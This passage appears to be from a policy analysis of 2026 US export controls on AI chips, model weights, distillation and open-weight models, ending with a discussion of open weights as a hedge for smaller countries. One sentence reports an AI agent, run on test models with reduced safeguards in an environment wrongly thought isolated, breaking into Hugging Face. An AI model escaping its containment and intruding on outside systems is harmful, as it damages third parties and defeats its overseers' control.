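| Renting chips to Chinese companies | BIS rule of November 2026 | In force, with existing providers given until February 2027 |
| Export of closed weights | AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced, repealed in November 2026 |
| Foreigners' use of a hosted closed model | Letters to Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5 restored in July with added safeguards |
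| Distillation of a hosted model | Advisory of September 2026 | Accusations published, sanctions raised in July |
| Publication of weights in the United States | None | Exempt |
| Download of Chinese weights | None of general scope | Ban under discussion since July |

The first five come before publication, and they are where the government has acted. Each has a practical limit. Distillation is hard to detect among millions of ordinary requests, and cutting off foreign users harms allies as well as rivals. Protecting closed weights from theft matters only while they are better than any free model, and by current measures that lead lasts a matter of months. Controlling chips has the advantage that few companies make them and a laboratory needs them again for every new model.

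The January 2026 rule on H200s linked chips and weights more directly. According to the National Law Review, it requires cloud firms receiving the chips to commit not to transfer model weights trained on them. This condition is untested because Nvidia has not been selling H200s to China, but it shows that a chip licence can include terms about the models trained on the chips. A government could in principle use such terms to regulate open releases by foreign companies that its own publication rules don't cover.

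None of the seven is aimed at the risk that AI systems already in use will misbehave. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that a substantial share of the near-term risk comes from how people deploy and contain capable models. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on closed models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards in an environment it wrongly believed to be isolated. Neither a chip rule nor a ban on open weights would have stopped the break-in.

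After June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to countries with no frontier developer includes keeping open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to American ones. They also find this hedge more politically exposed than people assume. Within about four months, Washington considered blocking Chinese models and Beijing drafted rules that could stop them from leaving China. Neither government had stopped the flow by early December. Copies already downloaded will keep working whatever the two governments decide, but a country that relies on them would lose access to the next version if the flow stopped.
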